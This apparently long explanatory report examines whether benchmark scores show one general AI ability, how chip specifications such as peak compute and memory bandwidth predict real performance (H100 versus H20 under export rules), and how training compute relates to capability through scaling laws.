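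Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition problems. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer suggests that AI developers took much the same approach until about March 2024, building larger models with more data, and then began to specialise.

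The last figure, 64%, is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. In Krakauer's random data for seven models and the same four benchmarks, the first component exceeded 64% about one time in 20. With four models, this would happen more often. The figure therefore can't show that the general factor had weakened, or even that one existed. Krakauer accepts that parallel analysis is impossible on so small a group and calls the apparent second factor a descriptive observation.

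Five benchmarks provide better evidence: the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the 2023–24 group to 77% in the middle group, with seven models in each. The models in each group were released fairly close together, so release date had less effect. But seven models are too few to measure the change precisely, and benchmark saturation could explain some of the fall, as could specialisation. Several of these benchmarks were nearly saturated by late 2024, so random errors probably made up more of the remaining differences between models. This lowers the correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

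Krakauer then subtracted the first component to see which correlations remained. Competition maths still correlated at 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic correlated at 0.53 with programming. School arithmetic and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Seven of the ten pairs had negative correlations, which Krakauer interprets as a sign that models improve at some tasks at the expense of others.

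However, the calculation itself produces most of those negative values. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so once that component is removed, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. A model above zero on one benchmark must therefore be below zero on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two clearly positive pairs are more informative because they go against this effect. They suggest that solving hard problems and carrying out routine steps are partly separate skills, though five benchmarks aren't enough to tell how separate they are.

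### A test on the models of 2026

Zhu tested whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that other tests don't. The study used more recent models, and Zhu fixed four predictions and their thresholds before the analysis. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

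Four of the benchmarks were economic. GDPval compares the quality of professional work, Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking require a model to use tools while dealing with a simulated user. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

Parallel analysis kept one factor. A single factor accounts for all of the common variation by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the largest was. It accounted for 74.5% of the common variation. Newer models also tended to score higher on this factor, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in it (R² = 0.505).

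Removing the date trend lowered the share by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The fall was just under the 15 points Zhu had predicted, and Zhu reported the prediction as failed. More importantly, the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which includes zero, so these data don't establish that the share fell at all. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. The share also depends on the units of the scores. A logistic conversion similar to the one that split Kearns's dominant factor raised Zhu's original share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

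Zhu had also predicted that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the date adjustment, but the results give only weak support for a separate economic ability. Under the rule set in advance, the benchmarks did not form their own factor, because parallel analysis again kept only one. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a test of broad knowledge had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, and Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classified as scientific programming, had a loading of 0.82. The three factors were also closely related, with two of the correlations at about 0.7.

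### Predicting a hidden benchmark

In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For each group of models, Zhu estimated the factors from the remaining models only, so that the hidden scores couldn't influence the predictions. Predictions from a plain average of the other benchmarks had an R² of 0.771, and using three factors raised this to 0.808.

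The improvement is small but probably not due to chance. The mean squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, included zero. Using three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the information the average leaves out is not specific to economic tasks.

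Zhu found the advantage of three factors over the average using linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. Two methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted all four economic benchmarks less accurately with three factors than with the average. The linear results deserve more weight, because the tree methods were less accurate overall and 96 configurations may be too few for them. But since the advantage reverses with the choice of method, it is weak evidence that models have several abilities.

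Similar tasks and formats could also explain the better predictions, even if all the benchmarks depended on one general ability. An average gives every benchmark the same weight, while three factors allow the prediction to rely more on benchmarks that resemble the hidden one. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, Terminal-Bench Hard was still available, and when Zhu hid τ³-Banking, τ²-Bench was. Zhu acknowledges that hiding the whole economic group at once would have been a stronger test.

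The general factor appears to reflect more than a model's release date. Predictions based only on release date and scale had an R² of 0.459, compared with 0.771 for the average of the other benchmarks. The average therefore contains a lot of information about a model that its date and scale do not. But the largest of the three factors had an R² of only 0.11 on its own. Zhu notes that its direction is poorly determined in these data, which may explain the low value. A first factor is evidently not always a good general score, even when it accounts for most of the common variation.

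### The smaller factors

Researchers who look beyond the dominant factor have found signs of specialisation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variation, less than in most of the other studies, probably in part because the benchmarks are more varied and include video, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game.

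The second component gives high weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video and the hardest maths problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant in parallel analysis. Epoch AI had filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have exaggerated the resemblance within each family. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's focus on agents that write code.

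*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. It compared six possible factor structures and favoured one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. That structure predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors also reached 0.95, so prediction alone couldn't rule out a structure with no general factor, but that structure was worse at reproducing the correlations between questions.

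The general factor rose steadily with model size. The factor specific to following instructions hardly changed with size, but it was much higher in models trained to use a chat format. These results are better evidence of separate abilities than Burnell and colleagues had, because they come from far more models and the analysis adjusts for model size and submitter. They aren't independent of Kearns's results, though, because both studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many entries there are modified versions of the same few models, so thousands of entries provide much less information than thousands of independently trained models would.

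Benchmark names were also an unreliable guide to where one ability ends and another begins. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. When they ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, only one model in the top 1% stayed there, while about 90% of those in the top 10% remained in that group. Like the ECI, the general factor is better for broad comparisons than for choosing among the top models.

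Comparing models with people requires more than one axis. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guess on GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single index can correctly rank the two benchmarks by difficulty for both groups. In 2026, researchers therefore extended the ECI to four axes and added nine levels of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. They named the axes fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests.

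On the science axis, leading models were above every human level. On abstract puzzles they were probably above average people but below experts.

The number of axes is uncertain, however. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. The question-answering axis may also reflect the history of testing more than ability, since its most typical benchmarks had no results from models released after mid-2024.

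### Separating one ability from many

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only make a model better at everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

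In both cases, a model that does well on some familiar benchmarks will probably do well on others. A dominant factor is good evidence for that prediction, but not for what causes the pattern. Adjusting for model size or release date doesn't identify the cause, because a single ability would itself grow with size and release date. Any correlations that remain after the adjustment don't prove that there is one ability, because a company with more money, better data and better engineers can improve separate abilities at the same time. Its models will then be better at most things than other models of the same size and age.

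Claudiness and the instruction-following factor give some support to the contingent explanation, since developers seem able to improve some abilities more than others. But the models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides the training in question, which is why Kearns makes no causal claim.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't prepared for and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. It also points out that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Researchers may also pay more attention to tests on which the leading models do badly, which would make low correlations seem more common than they are.

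A study by Haznitrama and colleagues shows how hard such results are to interpret. They adapted a well-known human test of completing patterns of shapes. On the version with images, models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But they tested only ten models, so the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. A low score might also reflect trouble reading the image rather than poor reasoning. Across all their tests, which also covered spatial updating and adapting to rule changes, the correlation with standard benchmarks was 0.86.

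An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could give some copies of a model extra training in a single skill, such as programming, and give other copies the same amount of training on ordinary text. They could then test all the copies on tasks with no obvious connection to programming. Because the copies start out identical, any consistent difference between the two groups must come from the programming training.

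Suppose the programming scores rose by 20 points. A rise of 15 or 20 points on unrelated tasks of similar difficulty would support the deep explanation, while no change would support the contingent one. An intermediate result seems more likely, and it would show how much of a gain in one skill carries over to others, which no analysis of leaderboard scores can measure. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other skills, since training in mathematics might carry over more widely than training in a particular programming language.

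Kearns suggests a related experiment in which researchers identify the parts of a network that one task depends on, alter those parts, and see which other tasks the model does worse on. Worse performance on many unrelated tasks would point to a shared mechanism. This experiment too would need controls, because damaging something basic, such as the ability to read the question, would lower every score without showing that the tasks require the same kind of reasoning.

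The number of separate abilities also affects how long the correlations are likely to last. If a single ability explains the scores, results on a new benchmark should correlate with existing ones without any special effort from developers. If the abilities are separate, scores will keep rising together only while developers keep improving each one, and a company that focuses on one skill could produce a model that the general factor describes poorly.

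## Do chip specifications show what a chip can do?

Chip specifications have standard units, unlike benchmark scores, and peak compute is measured on a ratio scale. But a buyer wants to know how long a chip will take to do a job, which depends on the job as well as the chip.

NVIDIA released the H100 in 2022 as its leading AI chip. It later designed the H20, a version from the same generation, to comply with US export rules. The H100's peak compute is nearly seven times as high as the H20's, but the H20 can be slightly faster at generating text.

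### The roofline model

To run a program, a chip has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines its speed. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, expressed this as a formula:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak compute and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves from memory. Multiplying it by memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, gives operations per second, the same unit as peak compute. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line slopes upwards while memory is the limit and goes flat once the chip reaches its peak, a shape that gives the roofline model its name. The line flattens at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak compute divided by memory bandwidth. Faster arithmetic doesn't speed up programs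 with an intensity below this point, and faster memory doesn't speed up programs above it.

Williams and colleagues tried the model on four computers and four scientific programs. An Intel Xeon system had the highest peak, at 75 billion operations per second, and an IBM Cell system had a peak of 29 billion. On one program, which multiplied tables consisting mostly of zeros, the Cell reached 11.8 billion and the Xeon 2.8 billion. Despite having the highest peak, the Xeon was the slowest computer on three of the four programs. It needed 6.7 operations per byte to reach its peak, and none of the programs did more than 1.64.

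All 16 results were within the model's limits. But the formula gives only the highest speed a chip could reach, and a badly written program can run much slower.

### The H100 against the H20

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The first figure applies only when at least two of every four numbers in a table are zero, so that the chip can skip them. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet (2024), the figure halves without this shortcut, to about 989 trillion. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* both list the H20 at 148 trillion, and the Wccftech article lists its bandwidth as 4.0 terabytes per second. A reader who missed the footnote would think the H100's peak was 13 times the H20's instead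 of 6.7 times.

The table shows the roofline limits, in trillions of operations per second.

| Operations per byte | H100 | H20 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 4.0 | H20 1.2 times as fast |
| 20 | 67 | 80 | H20 1.2 times as fast |
| 44 | 147 | 148 | about equal |
| 100 | 335 | 148 | H100 2.3 times as fast |
| 500 | 989 | 148 | H100 6.7 times as fast |

The H20 reaches its peak speed at 37 operations per byte and the H100 at about 295. Above 37, the H20 gets no faster, while the H100 keeps speeding up and overtakes the H20 at about 44 (148 / 3.35). Using 8-bit numbers doubles both peaks, which moves these ridge points to about 74 and 590, as *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates. The H100 then overtakes the H20 at about 88.

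Peak compute and memory bandwidth therefore form a two-dimensional performance space in which each chip reaches points that the other can't. Both dimensions have well-defined units, but the units don't determine which chip is better.

### Where AI work falls on the axis

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In simplified terms, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with every parameter for each token. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes. If the chip fetches a parameter and uses it for one token, it does two operations for two bytes, an intensity of 1 operation per byte. If it uses the parameter for 100 tokens before fetching the next, the intensity is 100. The intensity is therefore roughly the number of tokens the chip processes together.

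When a model writes an answer for one user, the chip processes only one token each time it reads the model's parameters, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, which occupy 16 gigabytes, the H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read them from memory and only about 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Memory speed therefore limits the H100 to about 209 tokens per second, compared with 250 for the H20.

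Reading the user's prompt is different because the model has the whole text from the start and can process all the tokens at once. According to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), compute limits this work once the prompt is longer than about 1,000 tokens. Training is also mostly limited by compute, since the training text is known in advance and the chip can process much of it together.

A company serving a model to many people can also raise the intensity of text generation by batching, or producing the next token for many users at once. The chip then fetches each parameter once and uses it for the whole batch. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason high-volume services use large batches. In the simple model, the H20 generates text faster with up to about 44 users per batch, and the H100 reaches its full advantage at about 295.

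Batching helps less with long conversations. For every new token, the chip has to reread the data it stores about that user's conversation. It can't share this data between users, so the intensity stays low even in a large batch. But Somala points out in *Ban the H20* that DeepSeek found a way to shrink the stored data by more than 90%, which shifts short and medium-length conversations towards the compute limit. A change in a model's design can therefore change which of two chips runs it faster.

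### What the measurements show

Measurements of prompt reading agree well with the roofline. *HBM Is Not All You Need* tested four models with 4,000-token prompts on an A100, the H100's predecessor. The chip used over 70% of its peak compute and left about 97% of its memory bandwidth idle. When *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with a quarter less memory bandwidth, reading a prompt took only 8% longer. On an H200, a later version of the H100, *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that a slower clock slowed prompt reading, while the main calculations in text generation were limited by memory at any clock speed.

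The predictions are less reliable for generation. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters generating text for one user. NVIDIA's small L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only about 3.7 times as fast. Something other than memory bandwidth was evidently limiting the H100's speed, so even the right specification can greatly exaggerate the difference between two chips.

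The 20% advantage over the H100 that is often quoted for the H20 in the policy debate calls for some caution. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, wrote that one of the chips for China was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. This was probably an estimate, since the chips were not yet in mass production, and it is almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths. IFP, a think tank that called for an end to H20 sales, also put the H20 20% ahead at inference, the general term for running a trained model. Somala, who also argued for a ban, gave the 20% advantage specifically for small batches. This matters a lot because inference also includes reading prompts and serving large batches, and the H100 should be well ahead at both.

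Tests on whole servers support this. LMSYS, which publishes work on the SGLang software for running models, reported that an H20 server running DeepSeek-R1 read 16,500 tokens per second and generated 5,700 with 4,096-token prompts. LMSYS's earlier *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported 52,300 and 22,300 for an H100 server with 2,000-token prompts. A summary of that work, *Deploying DeepSeek with SGLang*, gives a reading speed of about 50,300 with 4,000-token prompts. The H100 server was therefore about three times as fast at reading and nearly four times as fast at generating.

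The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different set-ups and prompt lengths, and longer prompts slow down generation. Still, the lead was nearly fourfold, whereas bandwidth alone would suggest a 16% deficit. The most likely reason is batching, since both tests aimed to produce as many tokens as possible. The gap in prompt reading was also less than half of what peak compute predicts, and neither specification alone would have correctly predicted the result for either task.

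For a single user, which chip is faster depends on how much reading and writing the request involves. If both chips run at their roofline limits and an H100 takes 1 second to read the prompt and 10 seconds to write the answer, an H20 would take 6.7 seconds to read and 8.4 to write. That is about 15 seconds in total, compared with 11 for the H100. The H20 finishes first only if the H100 would spend more than about 35 times as long writing as reading.

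Many large services, however, already read prompts on one group of chips and generate text on another. *HBM Is Not All You Need* argues that the cheapest arrangement pairs high-compute chips with high-bandwidth ones. In such a system the H20 could generate the text, and its weakness at reading prompts would matter much less.

### Transistor density

Transistor density is an even less direct measure of how fast a chip does a job. According to NVIDIA (2022), the A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres and the H100 has 80 billion on 814. Density therefore rose by a factor of 1.5, from about 66 million to 98 million transistors per square millimetre, while peak 16-bit compute rose by a factor of 3.2. Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.2 compared with the original 40-gigabyte A100.

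According to NVIDIA's breakdown, the H100 has 22% more groups of arithmetic units than the A100, each group does twice as much matrix arithmetic per clock cycle, and the clock is about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplied together, these give about 3.2 times the compute. Finer manufacturing made room for more units and allowed a faster clock, but redesigning the units contributed the most. Maximum power also rose from 400 to 700 watts, so some of the extra speed came from using more electricity.

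The H20 is an even clearer case because it seems to have the same transistor density as the H100 but a small fraction of the compute. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports that the H20 uses the H100's die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Peak compute per square millimetre, in the units of the US export rules, is 19.4 for the H100 and 2.9 for the H20.

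Manufacturers often sell chips with some of their circuits switched off. The full H100 design has 144 groups of arithmetic units, of which the main server version uses 132 and a smaller version uses 114. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the spare units let NVIDIA sell chips that have manufacturing defects. The H20 has far more switched off. Wccftech reports that it has 41% fewer cores than the top H100 and scored 28% lower in one synthetic test. Its peak compute is 85% lower, and its memory bandwidth is 19% higher. Each of these percentages is a fair comparison of one aspect of the two chips, which have the same transistor density.

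The names that manufacturers give to their production processes are an even worse guide to what a chip can do. Names such as "7 nm" once gave the length of a feature on the chip. But the transistors in Intel's 22-nanometre process, introduced in 2011, had gates 26 nanometres long and fins 8 nanometres wide, according to *The Node Is Nonsense*. NVIDIA's supplier made the A100 with a 7-nanometre process and the H100 with one called 4N. If the 7 and the 4 were real lengths in nanometres, transistor density would have tripled between the two chips.

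In 2020, Wong and colleagues proposed replacing these names with three densities: those of logic transistors, memory cells and the connections between the processor and main memory. Moore's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* reports that the best technology of the time had 38 million logic transistors, 383 million memory cells and 12,000 connections per square millimetre. (Wong and colleagues must count transistors differently from NVIDIA, since the A100 of the same year averaged 66 million per square millimetre.) The connection density is the most useful addition, because denser connections can carry more data between processor and memory, which logic density doesn't measure.

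The proposal is in effect a short capability profile for manufacturing, and it keeps its three numbers separate. But it describes what a factory can make, not what a company has chosen to sell. If the H20 and the H100 share a die, their logic densities are identical, and the other two numbers are probably very close. An official could not tell from these numbers that the H100 has nearly seven times the H20's peak compute.

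### Specifications that grow at different rates

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated growth rates for 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025.

| Specification | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak compute | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit peak compute | 51% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit peak compute | 20 to 40% | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
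| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Maximum power | 5% | about 15 years |

The ridge point keeps rising because peak compute grows faster than bandwidth. For 16-bit numbers, the ratio of peak compute to bandwidth rose by 32.5% a year. If that continued for five years from the H100, the ridge point would rise from about 295 operations per byte to about 1,200. A program that does just enough operations per byte to keep an H100 fully busy would use only about a quarter of the peak of a chip with that ridge point. Peak compute therefore increasingly overstates progress for tasks such as generating text.

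Which chip is fastest can also depend on the number format. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and NVIDIA's peak 64-bit speed fell after the H100 as the company devoted more of the chip to AI. Of the leading chips of 2025, AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 16 bits and 63 times as fast at 64 bits, but NVIDIA's was about 7 times as fast as AMD's at 32 bits. The two chips had similar memory sizes and bandwidths.

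Comparing chips in different number formats can also make progress look faster than it was. In 2024, NVIDIA reported a thousandfold gain in AI compute over eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this compares 16-bit operations on a 2016 chip with 4-bit operations on a 2024 chip, and counts the shortcut for zeros only for the later chip. The shortcut accounts for a factor of two. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 to 4 accounts for about another factor of four. The remaining gain is about 130-fold, which is still very large.

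### Links between chips, and software

Large models don't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026). At 8 bits each, they would fill the memory of 20 H100s, leaving no room for data from users' conversations. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and a chip is idle while it waits for data from another.

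The roofline model can include communication between chips as a third limit, equal to interconnect bandwidth times the number of operations for each byte sent to another chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100's links at 450 gigabytes per second in each direction within a server of eight chips. The H100's network card, which connects it to other servers, carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. To stay at its peak, an H100 has to do about 2,200 operations for each byte it sends to a chip in the same server and nearly 20,000 for each byte it sends to another server. Engineers therefore try to put the parts of a model that communicate most in the same server.

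Two earlier NVIDIA chips for China, the A800 and H800, had almost the same silicon as the A100 and H100 but slower links between chips. NVIDIA also cut the H800's 64-bit performance. Most AI programs would have run as fast on a single A800 or H800 as on the original chip, and the slower links mattered only when many chips worked together. DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work to make up for the slower links, which suggests that good engineering can recover part of the performance lost to a weaker specification.

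Software can change a chip's speed long after its sale. SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark that repeats the same tests as new software comes out. In SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4*, one update raised the output of the same 16 chips from 508 to 907 tokens per second per chip, a gain of 79%. The test ran only four requests at a time, a load at which the old software spent much of each step scheduling what to run next. The gain would be smaller on a busy system. But the 79% gain, which appears in no chip specification, is larger than the H200's advantage over the H100 in memory bandwidth.

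### When one figure is enough

Peak compute is still a useful measure. Large training runs mostly have high arithmetic intensity, so peak compute is the limit that matters most for them. New chip generations also usually improve everything at once. Peak compute, bandwidth, interconnect and density all rose between the A100 and the H100, so any one of the four was enough to tell which chip was better.

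The ranking also holds when chips run well below their peaks. Somala reports that training typically uses 30 to 50% of peak compute. If an H100 achieved only 30% and an H20 achieved 50%, the H100 would still be four times as fast. Within that range, peak compute can put two chips in the wrong order only if their peaks differ by a factor of less than about 1.7. Peak compute is therefore accurate enough for a rule that separates strong training chips from weak ones, provided the important gaps are large.

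Peak compute works less well for comparing chips that have the same peak. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, the H200 and H100 both peak at 989 trillion operations per second, but the H200's memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, 1.43 times the H100's. The two chips are equal by peak compute, although the H200 could be up to 43% faster at generating text.

A more serious weakness is that specifications rise together only because manufacturers choose to raise them together. A company that wants to sell the best possible chip has a reason to balance compute, memory and links. Once a law limits one specification, a company that sells to the restricted market has a reason to hold that one down and keep the others high. The H20 has less compute than the H100 but more memory bandwidth, even though the two chips are from the same generation, where a single figure should work best.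 Past correlations between specifications are therefore a poor guide to chips designed with the limit in mind.

The division between training and running a model has also become less clear. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the good attempts. IFP notes that developers also use models to generate training data. Suppose a training run on H100s spends 90% of its time generating text in small batches and 10% updating the model. At the roofline limits, the same run on an equal number of H20s would take about 1.4 times as long, instead of 6.7 times. The H100's advantage would grow with larger batches, so a regulator would need to know how developers divide their computing time before using peak compute to rank chips for this kind of training.

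## Does more computing power mean more capability?

Peak compute limits how many operations a developer can put into a model. It doesn't show whether extra operations make the model better at anything. The strongest evidence that they do comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to models of different sizes. These formulas relate training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. A common form is

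loss = *a* / *C*ᵇ + *e*,

where *C* is training compute and *e* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can always guess the next word. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the rest of the loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. The gains are regular, but each one costs far more than the last.

For language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model uses two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

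Governments focus on compute partly because of this regularity and partly for practical reasons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is unlike any other input to AI. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and that a company renting out the computers can verify it without learning how the model works.

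### From prediction error to task scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a lower loss doesn't show which tasks a model has improved at. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

Researchers at Apple tried to skip loss and forecast benchmark scores directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments and fitted the formula

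−log(accuracy) = *A* / *C*ᵅ

separately to each of 12 benchmarks, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. A model that starts at 6% accuracy then goes to 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. The same multiplication of compute adds 25 points in the middle of the range and only 8 near the top.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the performance of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and the largest average error was 5.6 points, on school arithmetic. Krajewski and colleagues also report that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average pass rate on the HumanEval programming tasks from models with a thousandth of its compute, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

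Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on the relation between loss and task scores and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

The two results are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues kept the model design and data almost constant, while Lourie and colleagues compared many different set-ups. A developer who controls the design and data can therefore forecast many scores from compute, at least over a modest range. An official who knows only how many chips a foreign company has can forecast them much less reliably. The Apple models were small, with at most 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, or about 3.6 × 10²² operations.

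Better forecasting methods don't necessarily help that official. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks, and it beat logistic scaling laws by 44% on average. But the network needs losses and scores from earlier in the same training run, which outsiders rarely have. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the high end of the scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, because later training can raise a model's scores a lot without changing that amount. This approach is more useful for regulation, since a regulator usually cares more about the best model someone could build with a cluster than about the average one.

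### Differences between model families

In an older study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured how much the training recipe matters. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

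Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9):

capability = *θ* × log(*C*) + *ν*.

The values of *θ* and *ν* differed between families. Suppose one family needs 10²³ operations to reach a level that another reaches with 10²², and the two lines have the same slope. A model from the first family with 5 × 10²² operations would be less capable than a model from the second with a fifth of the compute.

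The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because open model families typically have only three to five sizes, and a straight line often fits so few points well. The models studied also predate reasoning models. Still, the study explains how compute can be a good guide to capability within one company's models but a poor one across companies. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from weaker models, but they relied on its scores on simpler benchmarks because OpenAI had not disclosed its training compute.

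### Five fields with longer records

Other uses of computers have a longer history than language models. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares computing power with results in five fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
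| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less error | 73 to 94% | 18 to 22 per forecast length |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33, all from BP |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady improvement takes exponentially more computing power. For example, the US weather agency's error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while its computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

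As with capability scales, whether the gains count as steady depends partly on the unit. An extra 242 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four, so the gains in chess are exponential when measured in odds. Degrees of temperature are a less arbitrary unit, and gains measured in degrees clearly diminish as computing power grows.

The evidence is uneven. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five models. The oil result depends on an estimate that the success rate in finding oil would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if computing power had stayed the same. BP's computers became about 200,000 times as powerful between 1999 and 2020. At the estimated gain of 43 points per tenfold increase, that would have added more than 200 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%. Most of the estimated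 gain therefore offsets the estimated decline, and an error in one estimate would change the other.

The percentages in the table also don't separate hardware from better methods, because the two improved together. In chess, computing power explained 88% of the variation, but some of that may reflect better software. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions per second. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. They have better evidence that computing power causes improvement from engineers' experiments, such as running the same weather model for longer to see whether the forecast improves.

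### Algorithmic progress

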